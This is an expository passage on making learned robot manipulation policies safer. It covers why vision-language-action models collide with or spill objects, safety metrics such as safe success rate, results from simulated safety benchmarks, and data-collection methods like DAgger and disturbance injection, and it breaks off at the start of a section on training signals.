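# Making learned robot behaviour safer: broader training data, better training signals and runtime safety constraints

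## Why learned robot policies act unsafely, and how safety is measured

A learned robot policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into its next action. Engineers train it on data rather than writing a rule for every movement. Such policies can now make a robot arm pick up, carry and put away household objects when given a written instruction. But the arm may finish the job and still knock over a glass, spill what it carries or push far too hard against a cupboard. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated household tasks for testing robot safety, shows that this can happen without an attacker, on ordinary instructions in ordinary scenes.

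Researchers try to make learned policies safer in three ways. Some collect more varied training data, some change the training signal to penalise unsafe behaviour, and others add a separate layer that checks each action while the robot runs. Each approach is based on a different explanation of why policies act unsafely.

A robot arm might have to carry a cup of water across a table to a tray, with a vase in between. The straight path hits the vase, and a path around it takes a little longer. The arm must also keep the cup level all the way.

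### How a robot learns the task

In imitation learning, a person steers the arm through the task many times while a computer records what the cameras saw and what the arm did at each moment. Each recording is a demonstration. The commonest method, behaviour cloning, adjusts the network's parameters θ until the recorded actions become likely given the recorded observations. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write the quantity that training minimises as

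$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tau,l)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)\right]$$

Here D is the set of demonstrations, each pairing a recorded run τ with an instruction l. The symbol o≤t stands for everything the robot has observed up to step t, a_t for the action the person took, and π_θ for the probability the policy gives to that action. The loss depends only on how closely the policy's actions match the person's, and it falls as the match improves. The method's great strength is that people can show what they cannot easily put into a formula. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

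Reinforcement learning works from outcomes instead. The robot tries something, receives a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The goal is to maximise the expected sum of rewards,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\,\right]$$

where r_t is the reward at step t, the average E runs over the attempts that the policy with parameters θ makes, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards worth less. Trial and error on real machines costs time and wear, and somebody has to reset the scene after each attempt, so much of this training takes place in simulation.

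A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. A visual encoder turns the images into numerical features, a language model combines those features with the instruction, and an action decoder converts the result into motor commands. Developers first train the encoder and language model on images and text from the internet, then fine-tune the whole model on robot demonstrations, mostly with the behaviour-cloning loss above. One widely used collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. Many VLA models output a short sequence of future actions from a single observation, which makes the motion smoother but means the robot updates its actions less often in response to new observations.

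### Three causes of unsafe behaviour

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) distinguishes a policy's demonstrated abilities from its reliability once the robot leaves the laboratory. The arm with the cup may succeed in every demonstration video and still hit the vase in somebody's kitchen, for at least three reasons.

**The situation was missing from the data.** Suppose every demonstrator carried the cup well clear of the vase. The policy copies them closely but not perfectly, and its first action leaves the cup a centimetre off course. The camera image now differs slightly from anything in the recordings, so the next action is a little worse, and the cup drifts further. After dozens of steps the arm may be next to the vase, in a position from which no demonstrator ever had to recover. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, a 2025 textbook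 account, describes how each deviation leads to less familiar states, where the policy is less accurate and deviates further.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy meets in use and those in its training data. Here the policy causes the shift through its own errors, so a good score on recorded data proves little. Gao and colleagues stress that a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the robot acts on its own outputs. Formal bounds exist on how fast such errors can grow. According to *RESample* (2025), VLA models are particularly exposed because most of them learn from successful demonstrations, and a demonstration without mistakes doesn't show how to recover from one.

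The obvious remedy is more data, especially data on recovery. *InfraVLA* (2026) describes one way to gather it for robot navigation. The trained policy drives until it leaves the demonstrated path. At a random moment after that, a supervisor takes over and steers back to the path, and only this return is added to the training set.

**The training target measured completion but not contact.** Suppose now that the training data show the vase from every angle, and that reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 when the cup reaches the tray and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a straight path that takes 100 steps and topples the vase earns 0.99^100, or about 0.37. A careful detour of 120 steps earns about 0.30, so more effective training makes the policy more likely to topple the vase. Imitation learning has a milder form of the same problem. A loss that compares actions penalises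 a one-centimetre error towards the vase as much as one away from it, although only the first can break anything.

Gao and colleagues write that conditions a reward does not measure "remain unprotected". *Can Explicit Physical Feasibility Benefit VLA Learning?* (2026) provides some evidence by training one VLA model, RDT-1B, on the same 40 demonstrations with two different objectives. The version trained with an added signal about physical feasibility stayed farther from obstacles and reached its target more accurately. Since the demonstrations were identical, the difference must come from the objective. This suggests improving the training signal, for instance by adding a safety cost, which is a numerical penalty for events such as contact with an obstacle.

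**The hazard first appears at deployment.** A policy may have trained without a vase on the table and work flawlessly until a resident puts one there. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test for this from LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks. They judged that objects in LIBERO rarely get in the arm's way, so they added everyday objects to 16 of the tasks as obstacles, either close to the target or across the arm's path. This gave 32 scenarios, each with 50 random arrangements, for 1,600 attempts in total. A policy trained on the original tasks may not have learned to go around an obstacle such as a milk carton.

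This is also distribution shift, but it comes from a change in the room rather than from the policy's own errors. More data would help with obstacles that people can foresee, but they can't foresee all of them. Hu and colleagues argue that safety then depends on how well the model happens to generalise. They favour a safety filter, a runtime layer that checks each proposed action against the current positions of objects and corrects it when necessary.

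All three causes may contribute to a single broken vase. They can't be distinguished from the collision alone, but comparing scenes helps. If the arm hits the vase in a scene that closely matches the demonstrations, the cause cannot be a new hazard. If the arm hits it only after drifting off the demonstrated path, the first cause to suspect is missing recovery data.

### Success, violation and safe success

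Robotics benchmarks have traditionally reported whether the robot completed the task, which can miss unsafe side effects. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot must move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle stands on top of the can. The robot moves the can and the bottle falls, but the usual check still records a success.

Two yes-or-no facts about each attempt are enough for a better account. For attempt i out of N, let S_i be 1 if the robot finished the task and 0 otherwise, and let V_i be 1 if it broke a safety constraint at least once and 0 otherwise. Luo and colleagues define four rates:

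- Task success rate: SR = (1/N) Σ S_i
- Violation rate: VR = (1/N) Σ V_i
- Safe success rate: SSR = (1/N) Σ S_i(1 − V_i)
- Unsafe success rate: USR = (1/N) Σ S_i V_i

The last two add up to the first. It is tempting to think that success and violation rates together settle how often the robot succeeds safely, but they do not. Take 100 attempts at the cup task, with 80 successes and 40 episodes in which the arm hits the vase. Both of these robots fit that description:

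| | Succeeds safely | Succeeds with a collision | Fails safely | Fails with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Robot B | 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

All of robot A's collisions with the vase happen in attempts that succeed, while half of robot B's happen in attempts that fail. Because there are only 20 failures, at least 20 of the 40 collisions must happen in successful attempts, and all 40 could. The number of safe successes is therefore between 40 and 60. In general, with rates written as fractions, the safe success rate lies between max(0, SR − VR) and min(SR, 1 − VR). Finding the exact value requires checking each attempt.

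In *SafeStage*, four robot policies together succeeded in 33.7% of attempts and broke a constraint in 69.7%. Those two figures are compatible with a safe success rate anywhere from zero to about 30%. The actual rate was 9.8%, so roughly 71% of the successes were unsafe. That share is high partly because *SafeStage* built each of its 97 scenarios around a hazard, with at least one unsafe shortcut and at least one safe solution. It therefore describes how policies cope with hazards, not how often they would cause accidents in an average kitchen. In the 40 scenarios about the movement itself, such as carrying an apple to a bin past a stack of cans, the policies succeeded in 34.8% of attempts and did so safely in 17.1%.

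Luo and colleagues tested whether telling the robot to be careful makes it safer. Adding a general request for safety to the instruction raised safe success only from 9.8% to 10.1%. Describing the specific hazard in the instruction lowered task success to 22.0% and safe success to 5.9%.

A robot can also achieve a low violation rate by doing nothing. Three VLA models that Peng and colleagues tested without any training on their tasks looked safe in 78% to 83% of attempts, yet they completed at most 1.8% of them. In between half and four-fifths of those "safe" attempts, the arm never touched a relevant object. Peng and colleagues therefore split the violation rate into two factors, the probability that the robot engages with the task and the probability of a violation once it has. After fine-tuning, the violation rate of the VLA model π0 rose from 16.7% to 23.8% because the arm touched things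 far more often, even though violations per engaged attempt became rarer.

### What SafeVLA-Bench found

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between success and safety on tasks that robotics researchers already use. They left two simulated benchmarks unchanged and scored the recorded attempts for safety. Eighteen policies ran on LIBERO, with 200 attempts in each of its four groups of tasks. Nine ran on RoboCasa-365, a set of kitchen tasks, with 900 attempts each.

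The scoring uses eight constraints. Three cap contact force at 200 newtons, one for the arm against furniture, one for the held object against furniture, and one for any contact. The others forbid moving a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres, tilting a held object by more than 15 degrees in transport, letting it slip by 2 centimetres, exceeding 87 newton-metres of torque at a joint, and letting the arm hit itself. The limits come from safety standards, hardware specifications and similar outside references, so the tested policies' behaviour did not influence them. Constraints count only where they make sense, so the tilt rule does not apply to sliding a wine bottle into a rack, which requires tilting it.

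Each constraint gives a margin as well as a pass-or-fail result. For the force limit, the margin is the smallest value of 200 − F_t over the attempt, where F_t is the force in newtons at step t. An attempt is safe only if no applicable constraint has a negative margin. If the arm sets the cup down with a peak force of 150 newtons but moves the vase 8 millimetres, the force margin is +50 newtons and the vase margin is −3 millimetres, so the attempt is unsafe.

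The "safety" rate is the share of all attempts, including failures, that break no applicable constraint. In the LIBERO results, π0.5, a VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence, has a 96.6% success rate and a 77.6% safety rate. The safety rate is higher than the safe success rate because it also counts attempts that failed without breaking a constraint. A separately reported 21.4% of all attempts succeeded unsafely, and subtracting this from 96.6% gives a safe success rate of 75.2%. The table gives safe success rates for some other policies, calculated the same way.

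| Policy | Benchmark | Success (%) | Safety (%) | Unsafe success (%) | Safe success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | LIBERO | 97.6 | 82.0 | 17.0 | 80.6 |
| π0.5 | LIBERO | 96.6 | 77.6 | 21.4 | 75.2 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | LIBERO | 94.2 | 72.0 | 24.0 | 70.2 |
| OpenVLA-7B | LIBERO | 69.4 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 58.6 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | RoboCasa-365 | 81.9 | 50.1 | 37.7 | 44.2 |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | RoboCasa-365 | 43.1 | 52.0 | 20.0 | 23.1 |

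OpenVLA-7B and π0.5 have almost the same safety rate but differ by more than 16 points in safe success. Across LIBERO, the fifteen policies with more than 90% success still broke a constraint in 18% to 28% of attempts. In the RoboCasa-365 kitchens, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successes were unsafe.

Fan and colleagues conclude that higher success does not bring greater safety. The last two rows of the table support this when safety is measured by the safety rate, which stays near 50% while success almost doubles. But safe and unsafe successes each almost double too, so the better policy completes more tasks both with and without causing harm. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious a collision is.

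An independent test, *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), gave similar results. It counted violations per opportunity, such as each time the robot grasps or releases an object, so that policies that act more often are not at a disadvantage. On LIBERO, more successful policies were also clearly safer by this measure. On RoboCasa365, more successful policies tended to be less safe, which *SafeManip* describes as an inversion. That correlation is based on five policies and is not statistically significant, so the more cautious interpretation is that success on this harder benchmark indicates little about safety.

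Absolute safety rates depend heavily on where the limits are set. Lowering the force limit from 200 newtons to 100 reduces the average safety rate on RoboCasa-365 from 49.1% to 26.3%, while raising it to 500 newtons increases the rate to 76.8%. Many violations are also very short. On LIBERO, a typical breach of the force limit lasts a single control step, a twentieth of a second, and the simulator does not reproduce brief impacts accurately. When Fan and colleagues counted only breaches of at least two steps, 64% of the force violations on LIBERO disappeared. Even then, the fifteen most successful policies remained unsafe in 10% to 22% of attempts. The ranking of the policies is more robust than the percentages, and changed only modestly when the limits were moderately shifted.

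Evidence from real hardware is limited. The hardware test consisted of 40 attempts on a small, cheap arm, with two of the eight constraints judged from video. Of the 26 successes, four were unsafe because the object slipped or fell too early, though it still landed in the box. These cases show that unsafe success also happens on real hardware, but they give little indication of how common it is.

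Fan and colleagues added no new obstacles to the tasks, so hazards that first appear at deployment are unlikely to explain the gap on LIBERO. Drift into unfamiliar states probably explains part of it, since 58% of failed attempts broke a constraint, compared with 22% of successful ones. For the violations in successful attempts, Fan and colleagues point to a training target that never penalised unsafe routes. They tested this by pairing safe and unsafe successes of π0.5 that started from the same position, and training the model to prefer the safe one. On one group of LIBERO tasks, its safety rate rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average, while its success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The model could not have learned this difference from success labels alone, because both attempts in every pair had succeeded.

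Some constraint violations may result from how the tasks are set up. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful attempt by every policy broke a constraint. Either the task as designed can hardly be done without hard contact, or the limit is wrong for it, and no training method will show which explanation is right.

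## The case for broader training data

A person who steers a robot arm past a vase follows many unwritten rules, such as slowing down near glass, and a policy that imitates this person closely enough will follow them too. The case for broader training data is that if the demonstrations cover enough rooms, objects, near-misses and recoveries, the policy will learn safe behaviour by imitation, and engineers won't have to list the hazards, tune penalties or build a separate checking system. On this view, a collision shows that the data has a gap, which engineers should fill with more demonstrations.

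The approach also adds no computation while the robot runs, and it can work from camera images alone, without a separate system to locate each object exactly. The amount of data needed depends on how quickly small errors grow.

### How errors grow over an episode

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of imitation errors can grow with the square of the episode length. Suppose an episode has T steps, each bad step costs at most 1, and on the expert's own path the policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε per step. The chance of at least one mistake is then at most Tε. After a mistake the robot may be somewhere unfamiliar and act badly at every remaining step, which costs at most T. Writing C(π) for the expected total cost of the learned policy and C(π*) for that of the expert, this gives

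$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a way to slow this growth. They called it DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, and it works in rounds:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and a first policy trains on the recordings.
2. The robot runs that policy. For every state it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake, the expert supplies the action that he or she would have taken.
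3. These corrections join all the earlier data, a new policy trains on the whole collection, and the robot runs again.

In early rounds, the expert can take control part of the time so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with states that a better policy would never visit.

The policy now learns from states that it reaches itself. Let ε be its error rate on those states, and let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine handing control to the expert one step later each time. Each delay adds at most u times the chance of a wrong action at that step, and over T steps this adds up to

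$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

In an episode of 100 steps with an error rate of 0.001 per step, the first bound allows an extra cost of 100² × 0.001 = 10, or ten bad steps. If a mistake adds one bad step before the expert is back on course, u is 1 and the second bound allows 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. DAgger's own guarantee is somewhat looser. It applies to the best policy found over a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, and it includes an additional constant. The error rate may also be higher than before, because the policy has to match the expert in many more kinds of state.

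These figures count every bad step, whereas a violation rate counts an attempt once, however long the bad stretch lasts. If the only penalty is 1 for breaking the vase, plain imitation has a bound of Tε = 0.1, because the robot has to make a mistake before the vase breaks. Corrections improve on this only when mistakes leave room to recover. If an expert who takes over after any wrong action can still save the vase 19 times out of 20, u is 0.05 and the bound falls to 0.005. But u depends on the worst action in the worst state that the policy visits. If the policy brings the arm so close that one wrong movement topples the vase, u is 1 again and corrections no longer improve the bound. Ross and colleagues acknowledge more generally that u can grow with T where the expert cannot recover from a mistake, and that their method may then guarantee no more than plain imitation.

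Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that learning from recordings alone can avoid quadratic growth. With the logarithmic loss that behaviour cloning commonly uses, a deterministic expert and one network for all time steps, the number of demonstrations needed grows only linearly with episode length. That number need not grow at all if the total reward stays within a fixed range. They also proved that expert corrections cannot improve on this in general without further assumptions about the policies.

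Their result requires the policy to match the expert's actions exactly most of the time. That is realistic for choosing a word or a chess move, but not for setting a joint angle, which will always be off by a small amount. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially with continuous actions like this. For example, an error that grows by 5% per step becomes about 130 times larger over 100 steps. This can happen even when the expert moves smoothly and the physical system settles down by itself after a push, if the learned policy is also smooth and chooses one action at a time. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's normal runs can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

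The same analysis contains good news for the data approach. Simchowitz and colleagues found that plain behaviour cloning escapes the problem when the expert's runs are spread widely enough. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, turned this into a recipe. While the expert acts, a computer adds random noise to the movement, but the recording keeps the action that the expert intended:

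$$x_{t+1} = f\big(x_t,\ \pi^*(x_t) + \sigma z_t\big), \qquad \text{recorded pair: } \big(x_t,\ \pi^*(x_t)\big)$$

Here x_t is the state, f describes how the system moves, z_t is random noise and σ sets its size. The noise pushes the robot furthest in the directions where the system amplifies errors, so the recordings contain the most recoveries where the policy will need them most. Some runs must be noise-free, because noisy runs drift from the expert's normal path. The data is collected once, before training, rather than in repeated rounds as in DAgger. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, large enough noise worked about as well as methods that repeatedly query the expert.

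Zhang and colleagues also showed that a policy can avoid exponential growth in its errors by carrying out short sequences of actions without taking new observations in between, as many VLA models do. This works when the underlying system is stable, which a low-level position controller usually ensures for a robot arm. However, it also makes these models slower to react to a new obstacle.

### Which kinds of variety matter

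A policy learns little more from a thousand recordings of the same cup on the same table than from the first hundred. Training data can be varied in several ways, each of which addresses a different problem.

| What varies | In the cup task | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes and objects | Different kitchens, tables and vases | The policy does not recognise an unfamiliar obstacle |
| Simulator settings | Random lighting, textures, camera angles and friction | The policy relies on incidental features of one setting |
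| Paths | Some demonstrators pass the vase on the left, others on the right | The usual route is blocked |
| Avoidance | The vase stands directly in the way | The policy has only practised on clear tables |
| Disturbances | Something pushes the arm towards the vase while a person steers | The policy drifts close to the vase and has no example of recovery |

Varying the simulator's settings at random is called domain randomisation. If ξ stands for one choice of lighting, textures, friction and so on, training minimises the average loss over many such choices,

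$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[L(\theta;\xi)\big]$$

A feature that changes at random between demonstrations does not help predict the right action, so the network is unlikely to learn to rely on it. With enough variation, the policy should treat a real kitchen as one more random setting. In *SafeMimic*, Bahety, Balaji and colleagues (2025) used randomised simulations to train networks that predict whether an action will lead to a collision, excessive force or a lost grasp. They then used these networks on a real robot without further training. To narrow the gap between simulation and reality, they gave the networks three-dimensional point clouds rather than colour images.

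To learn how to move away from a vase, however, a policy needs demonstrations that start close to it. Random lighting does not provide these, and expert demonstrators seldom get that close unless asked to.

### Pushing the demonstrator towards danger

In *SAFE-GIL*, Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024) deliberately led experts into dangerous states. While the expert steers, a computer adds a disturbance that pushes the robot towards the nearest failure, and the expert has to steer away. As in the random-noise recipe, the training data contain only the expert's intended action.

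The computer pushes the robot in the direction that lowers the reachability value V(x) fastest. V(x) is the worst safety margin the robot will meet from state x if it acts as safely as it can. If V(x) is below zero, the robot can no longer avoid a violation. The computer draws the strength of the push at random at every step, from zero up to a chosen limit. This produces both mild and serious near-misses and keeps the push from forcing the robot into the obstacle every time.

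In the first experiment, a simulated wheeled robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, from 100 random starting positions. The trained policy collided in 19% of attempts with disturbances of up to 20% of the robot's maximum turning rate, 11% with disturbances of up to 40%, and 7% with disturbances of up to 60%. Plain behaviour cloning collided far more often, especially with few demonstrations. Replacing the targeted pushes with random noise did not improve safety, and neither did DART, which adapts the noise to the policy's errors.

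The finding that random noise is enough seems to conflict with this result because the two groups measured different things. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely the policy follows the expert's path, and Ciftci and colleagues counted collisions. Noise in every direction produces examples of recovery near the normal path. If that path runs well clear of the obstacles, few of these recoveries begin at the edge of an obstacle, where the robot's next move determines whether it collides. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025), which describes a successor method, reports slightly better results for DART. DART brought some improvement, mainly by making imitation more accurate, but targeted disturbances were still safer.

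Raising the limit improved safety but worsened performance, since more of the training data came from emergencies and less of it showed how to do the job well. In the wheeled-robot experiment, raising the limit from 20% to 60% made the safe runs about 6% worse by the expert's own measure. In a second experiment, a simulated aircraft had to taxi along a runway using only camera images. Raising the limit from 10% to 50% of the maximum steering reduced the share of runs that left the runway from 66% to 11%, but increased the mean squared distance from the centreline by almost half.

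The aircraft experiment also provides the best argument for broader training data over reliance on a runtime filter. Given the aircraft's exact position, a filter kept the aircraft on the runway under a plain imitation policy, but the aircraft stayed near the edge because the policy had never learned to recover to the centre. When the filter had to estimate the position from images, it intervened too little and too late. Even with 10,000 additional training images for the estimator, the aircraft left the runway only slightly less often than with no filter.

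Finally, a person demonstrated flying a small real quadrotor between obstacles a handful of times. Each trained policy then made five flights in each of four obstacle layouts, two of them new. Plain imitation crashed in 11 of 20 flights and SAFE-GIL in none. Twenty flights without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 14%, but the difference between the two methods is too large to be luck. A filter added to the plain policy prevented every crash in the easiest layout but allowed 40% in a harder one, because its model of the quadrotor ignored the delay between a command and the resulting tilt. SAFE-GIL used a similarly simplified model, but an inaccurate model does less harm during data collection, where it makes a near-miss slightly less useful, than in flight, where it can cause a crash.

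SAFE-GIL still depends on safety analysis, but engineers use it before deployment instead of during it. They need a definition of failure, a model of the robot's motion and a reachability calculation, which takes a great deal of computation for systems with many moving parts. The expert must also be able to recover from the pushes, which becomes impossible if they are too strong. Ciftci and colleagues found the best balance at 20% to 30% of the control range. The method also needs someone to control the robot, so, as Bahety and colleagues point out, it does not suit robots that learn from videos of people, where there is no robot to push.

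### Tracing outcomes back to demonstrations

Collecting more data is expensive, and some demonstrations make a policy worse. *CUPID* (2025), a method that Agia also presents in the dissertation on reliability, estimates how much each demonstration contributes to what the robot does later. It uses influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating what would change if one training example were missing, without training the network again. In the general form, removing demonstration z from a set of n changes the expected return J by about

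$$\Delta J \approx \frac{1}{n}\ \nabla_\theta J^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

where ℓ(z) is the training loss on that demonstration and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The last two factors describe how the network's parameters would move if z were gone. The first describes whether such a move makes the robot more successful, and engineers can estimate it from a set of recorded attempts. If ΔJ is positive, the policy would do better without z.

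If the arm keeps clipping the vase on its left side, the estimate may link these failures to six demonstrations by one hurried operator. Engineers can remove those six or look for new demonstrations with the opposite effect. Agia studied the method in datasets of mixed quality, in tasks where some demonstrated strategies are less robust than others, and in data with misleading correlations. One such correlation would be if every detour around a vase happened under the same lamp.

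How safe the selected demonstrations are depends largely on how engineers score the attempts. If the return rewards only completion, the method will favour demonstrations that hurry past the vase, because those lead to success. To select for safety, the return has to reward completing the task safely. Failure data can also guide collection. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), a dataset of 124,354 robot runs with diverse failures across 85 tasks, includes exploratory studies that use failure labels to select demonstrations and decide which corrections to record next.

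### A large test of the approach

In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark and a training set to test how much safe, varied demonstrations can help. Their scene generator uses a written description of each task, which specifies the goal, the safety constraints that apply at every step, the range of starting positions, and the settings for cameras, appearance and sensor noise. The constraints forbid contact with certain objects and limit the gripper's force. Obstacles can stand still or move along lines and circles. The generator produced 7,603 different scenes with 953 objects and 462 combinations of a human hand holding an object.

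Steering a robot through thousands of scenes would take too long, so Cui and colleagues had people specify only a few key poses for each task, such as the positions just before and during a grasp. They defined each pose relative to the object, so it remains valid when the object moves. Each pose has five variants, and the computer picks one at each stage, which gives 625 combinations for a four-stage task. CuRobo, a motion planner that is given the exact position of every obstacle, then calculates a path on which neither the robot nor the object it holds touches anything. Human effort fell from 7.4 to 1.8 minutes per task. Cui and colleagues generated 500 paths for each of 40 tasks, and 19,664 of the 20,000 paths remained after people checked them.

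The benchmark has 75 tasks in five groups. Four concern physical safety: grasping objects by a suitable part, working with a person, avoiding obstacles on a table, and avoiding a hand that holds an object in the air. The fifth tests whether a model refuses dangerous instructions. Each group has three levels. L0 uses familiar, mostly static situations. L1 changes positions or adds moving obstacles. L2 uses object orientations, instruction wordings, obstacle shapes, hand postures and held objects that are not in the training set.

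Eight existing VLA models were trained further to imitate the demonstrations, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Each model then attempted every task ten times with each of three random seeds. A safety violation ended the attempt and counted as a failure, so the success rates below count only attempts that completed the task without a violation.

| Model | Grasping, L0 / L1 / L2 (%) | Working with a person (%) | Tabletop obstacles (%) | Hand-held obstacles (%) |
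|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 6.0 / 8.0 / 4.0 | 4.0 / 22.0 / 0.7 | 13.3 / 3.3 / 12.7 | 0.0 / 20.7 / 0.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 50.0 / 79.3 / 1.3 | 68.0 / 80.0 / 68.7 | 65.3 / 41.3 / 40.0 | 61.3 / 50.7 / 42.7 |
| π0 | 34.7 / 38.0 / 11.3 | 26.0 / 30.0 / 20.7 | 0.7 / 10.7 / 0.7 | 3.3 / 4.7 / 0.7 |
| π0.5 | 78.7 / 59.3 / 35.3 | 84.7 / 88.7 / 83.3 | 58.0 / 62.7 / 56.7 | 55.3 / 58.7 / 51.3 |
| UniVLA | 37.3 / 21.3 / 10.7 | 46.7 / 44.0 / 22.0 | 38.7 / 33.3 / 34.7 | 18.0 / 30.0 / 19.3 |
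| VLA-JEPA | 60.7 / 44.0 / 16.7 | 81.3 / 83.3 / 59.3 | 52.7 / 48.0 / 49.3 | 44.7 / 53.3 / 46.7 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.3 / 44.0 / 13.3 | 69.3 / 80.7 / 68.0 | 53.3 / 46.0 / 48.0 | 50.7 / 52.0 / 49.3 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 64.7 / 51.3 / 19.3 | 74.7 / 85.3 / 73.3 | 55.3 / 48.7 / 52.7 | 50.7 / 54.7 / 50.0 |

π0.5 was the best model overall, and Cui and colleagues credit its earlier training on internet data and on planning subtasks. The ranking also reflects how long each model trained. π0 and π0.5 both took 30,000 training steps, but π0.5 processed eight times as many examples in each, so the poor results of π0 may not be due to its design.

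New obstacle shapes hardly affected the stronger models. π0.5 fell only from 58.0% to 56.7% on the table. New object orientations had a much larger effect, with π0.5 falling from 78.7% to 35.3% and OpenVLA-OFT from 50.0% to 1.3%. The policies handled new versions of situations in their training data, but did much worse when they needed a grasp angle that was not in the demonstrations.

The clearest evidence for broader training data comes from models trained without it. With no fine-tuning on these tasks, π0.5 collided in 75.7% of attempts. After fine-tuning on demonstrations without obstacles, it still collided in 60.3%. After training on the full dataset, which includes demonstrations of avoidance, it collided in 10.0% of attempts around unfamiliar hand-held objects. The figures come from separate tests, so the comparison is approximate, but OpenVLA-OFT shows the same pattern, with collision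 rates of 80.3%, 64.0% and 11.7%.

Adding more demonstrations of the same tasks had a smaller effect. Going from 50 to 500 per task reduced the collision rate of π0.5 from 12.7% to 10.0% and raised its safe success from 48.9% to 51.3%. With the benchmark's usual 150 attempts per figure, the drop in collision rate would be a difference of four collisions, which could be chance. For OpenVLA-OFT, the collision rate fell from 20.0% to 11.7%. Two data points are too few to establish a trend, but if each further tenfold increase in data reduced collisions by the same proportion as it did for OpenVLA-OFT, getting from 11.7% to about 1% would take some 40,000 times as many demonstrations. Because the experiment kept the set of tasks fixed, it does not show how quickly collisions would fall if the number of different training environments grew, which matters more for a robot that has to work in an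 unfamiliar home.

Varied training data taught π0.5 more than memorised detours. When Cui and colleagues removed all the obstacles from the table, a situation absent from the training set, the model took a direct path to its target. With image noise, new backgrounds or unfamiliar objects, its collision rate stayed between 2.0% and 3.3%, compared with 2.7% in the original scenes. Rearranging the objects raised the collision rate to 6.3% but lowered safe success only from 58.0% to 56.3%, so a success score alone would have hidden most of the change.

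Most of the remaining failures happen without a collision. In the original tabletop scenes, π0.5 succeeded in 58.0% of attempts, collided in 2.7%, and did neither in about 39%. Cui and colleagues found that some robots stopped too cautiously, swung back and forth until time ran out, or moved into positions from which the arm could not continue. Others smoothly grasped the wrong object without colliding, often because two objects looked alike. The motion planner, which is given the exact geometry, had no collisions and succeeded in 87.0% of attempts in the test with unfamiliar hand-held objects, compared with 51.3% for π0.5. Most of those tasks were therefore possible, and the policies failed because they could not yet turn images into equally good paths.

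Physical demonstrations are also unlikely to teach a robot which requests to refuse. Cui and colleagues tested refusal separately, using two models not trained on their data. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of openly harmful instructions but only 20% of those whose danger depended on context. RynnBrain-CoP, which reasons about physical consequences before answering, refused 56% of the openly harmful instructions and 36% of the context-dependent ones.

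All of these results come from simulation. The one demonstration on real hardware used π0 with a runtime filter, and without the filter the arm knocked over a bottle.

### Can safe examples show what to avoid?

Every demonstration in *LIBERO-Safety* is free of collisions, and Cui and colleagues list the lack of unsafe examples as a limitation. Critics of the data approach see a deeper problem in that demonstrations record where people went but not why they avoided other paths. If every demonstrator passes a vase at 20 centimetres, for example, the recordings do not show whether 10 centimetres would be dangerous or merely unnecessary.

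Training on a demonstration of the right action also makes a policy less likely to take the wrong ones, because the probabilities the policy gives to its possible actions in a state add up to one. When training makes "move away from the vase" more likely, it makes "carry on towards the vase" less likely, even though no demonstration has shown the collision. The data need to include the right action in dangerous states, and DAgger and SAFE-GIL provide such examples. The quadrotor made 20 flights without a crash after learning from a person who kept steering away from obstacles, and training on collision-free paths in *LIBERO-Safety* removed most of the collisions.

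This answers the objection for states that the data cover. Between those states the policy has to generalise, and the critics are right that imitation gives it no measure of danger there. More demonstrations can make errors smaller in every direction, but the behaviour-cloning loss does not prioritise the errors that break the vase.

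## The case for better training signals

Behaviour cloning penalises an error towards a vase the same as an equally large error away from it. Supporters of better training signals argue that robots knock things over because their training doesn't teach them that contact matters. If engineers penalise contact during training, the policy can learn from its own attempts which mistakes break things, including mistakes that no demonstrator made. As with broader data, the result is a single policy that needs no runtime filter.

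### From a fixed penalty to a budget

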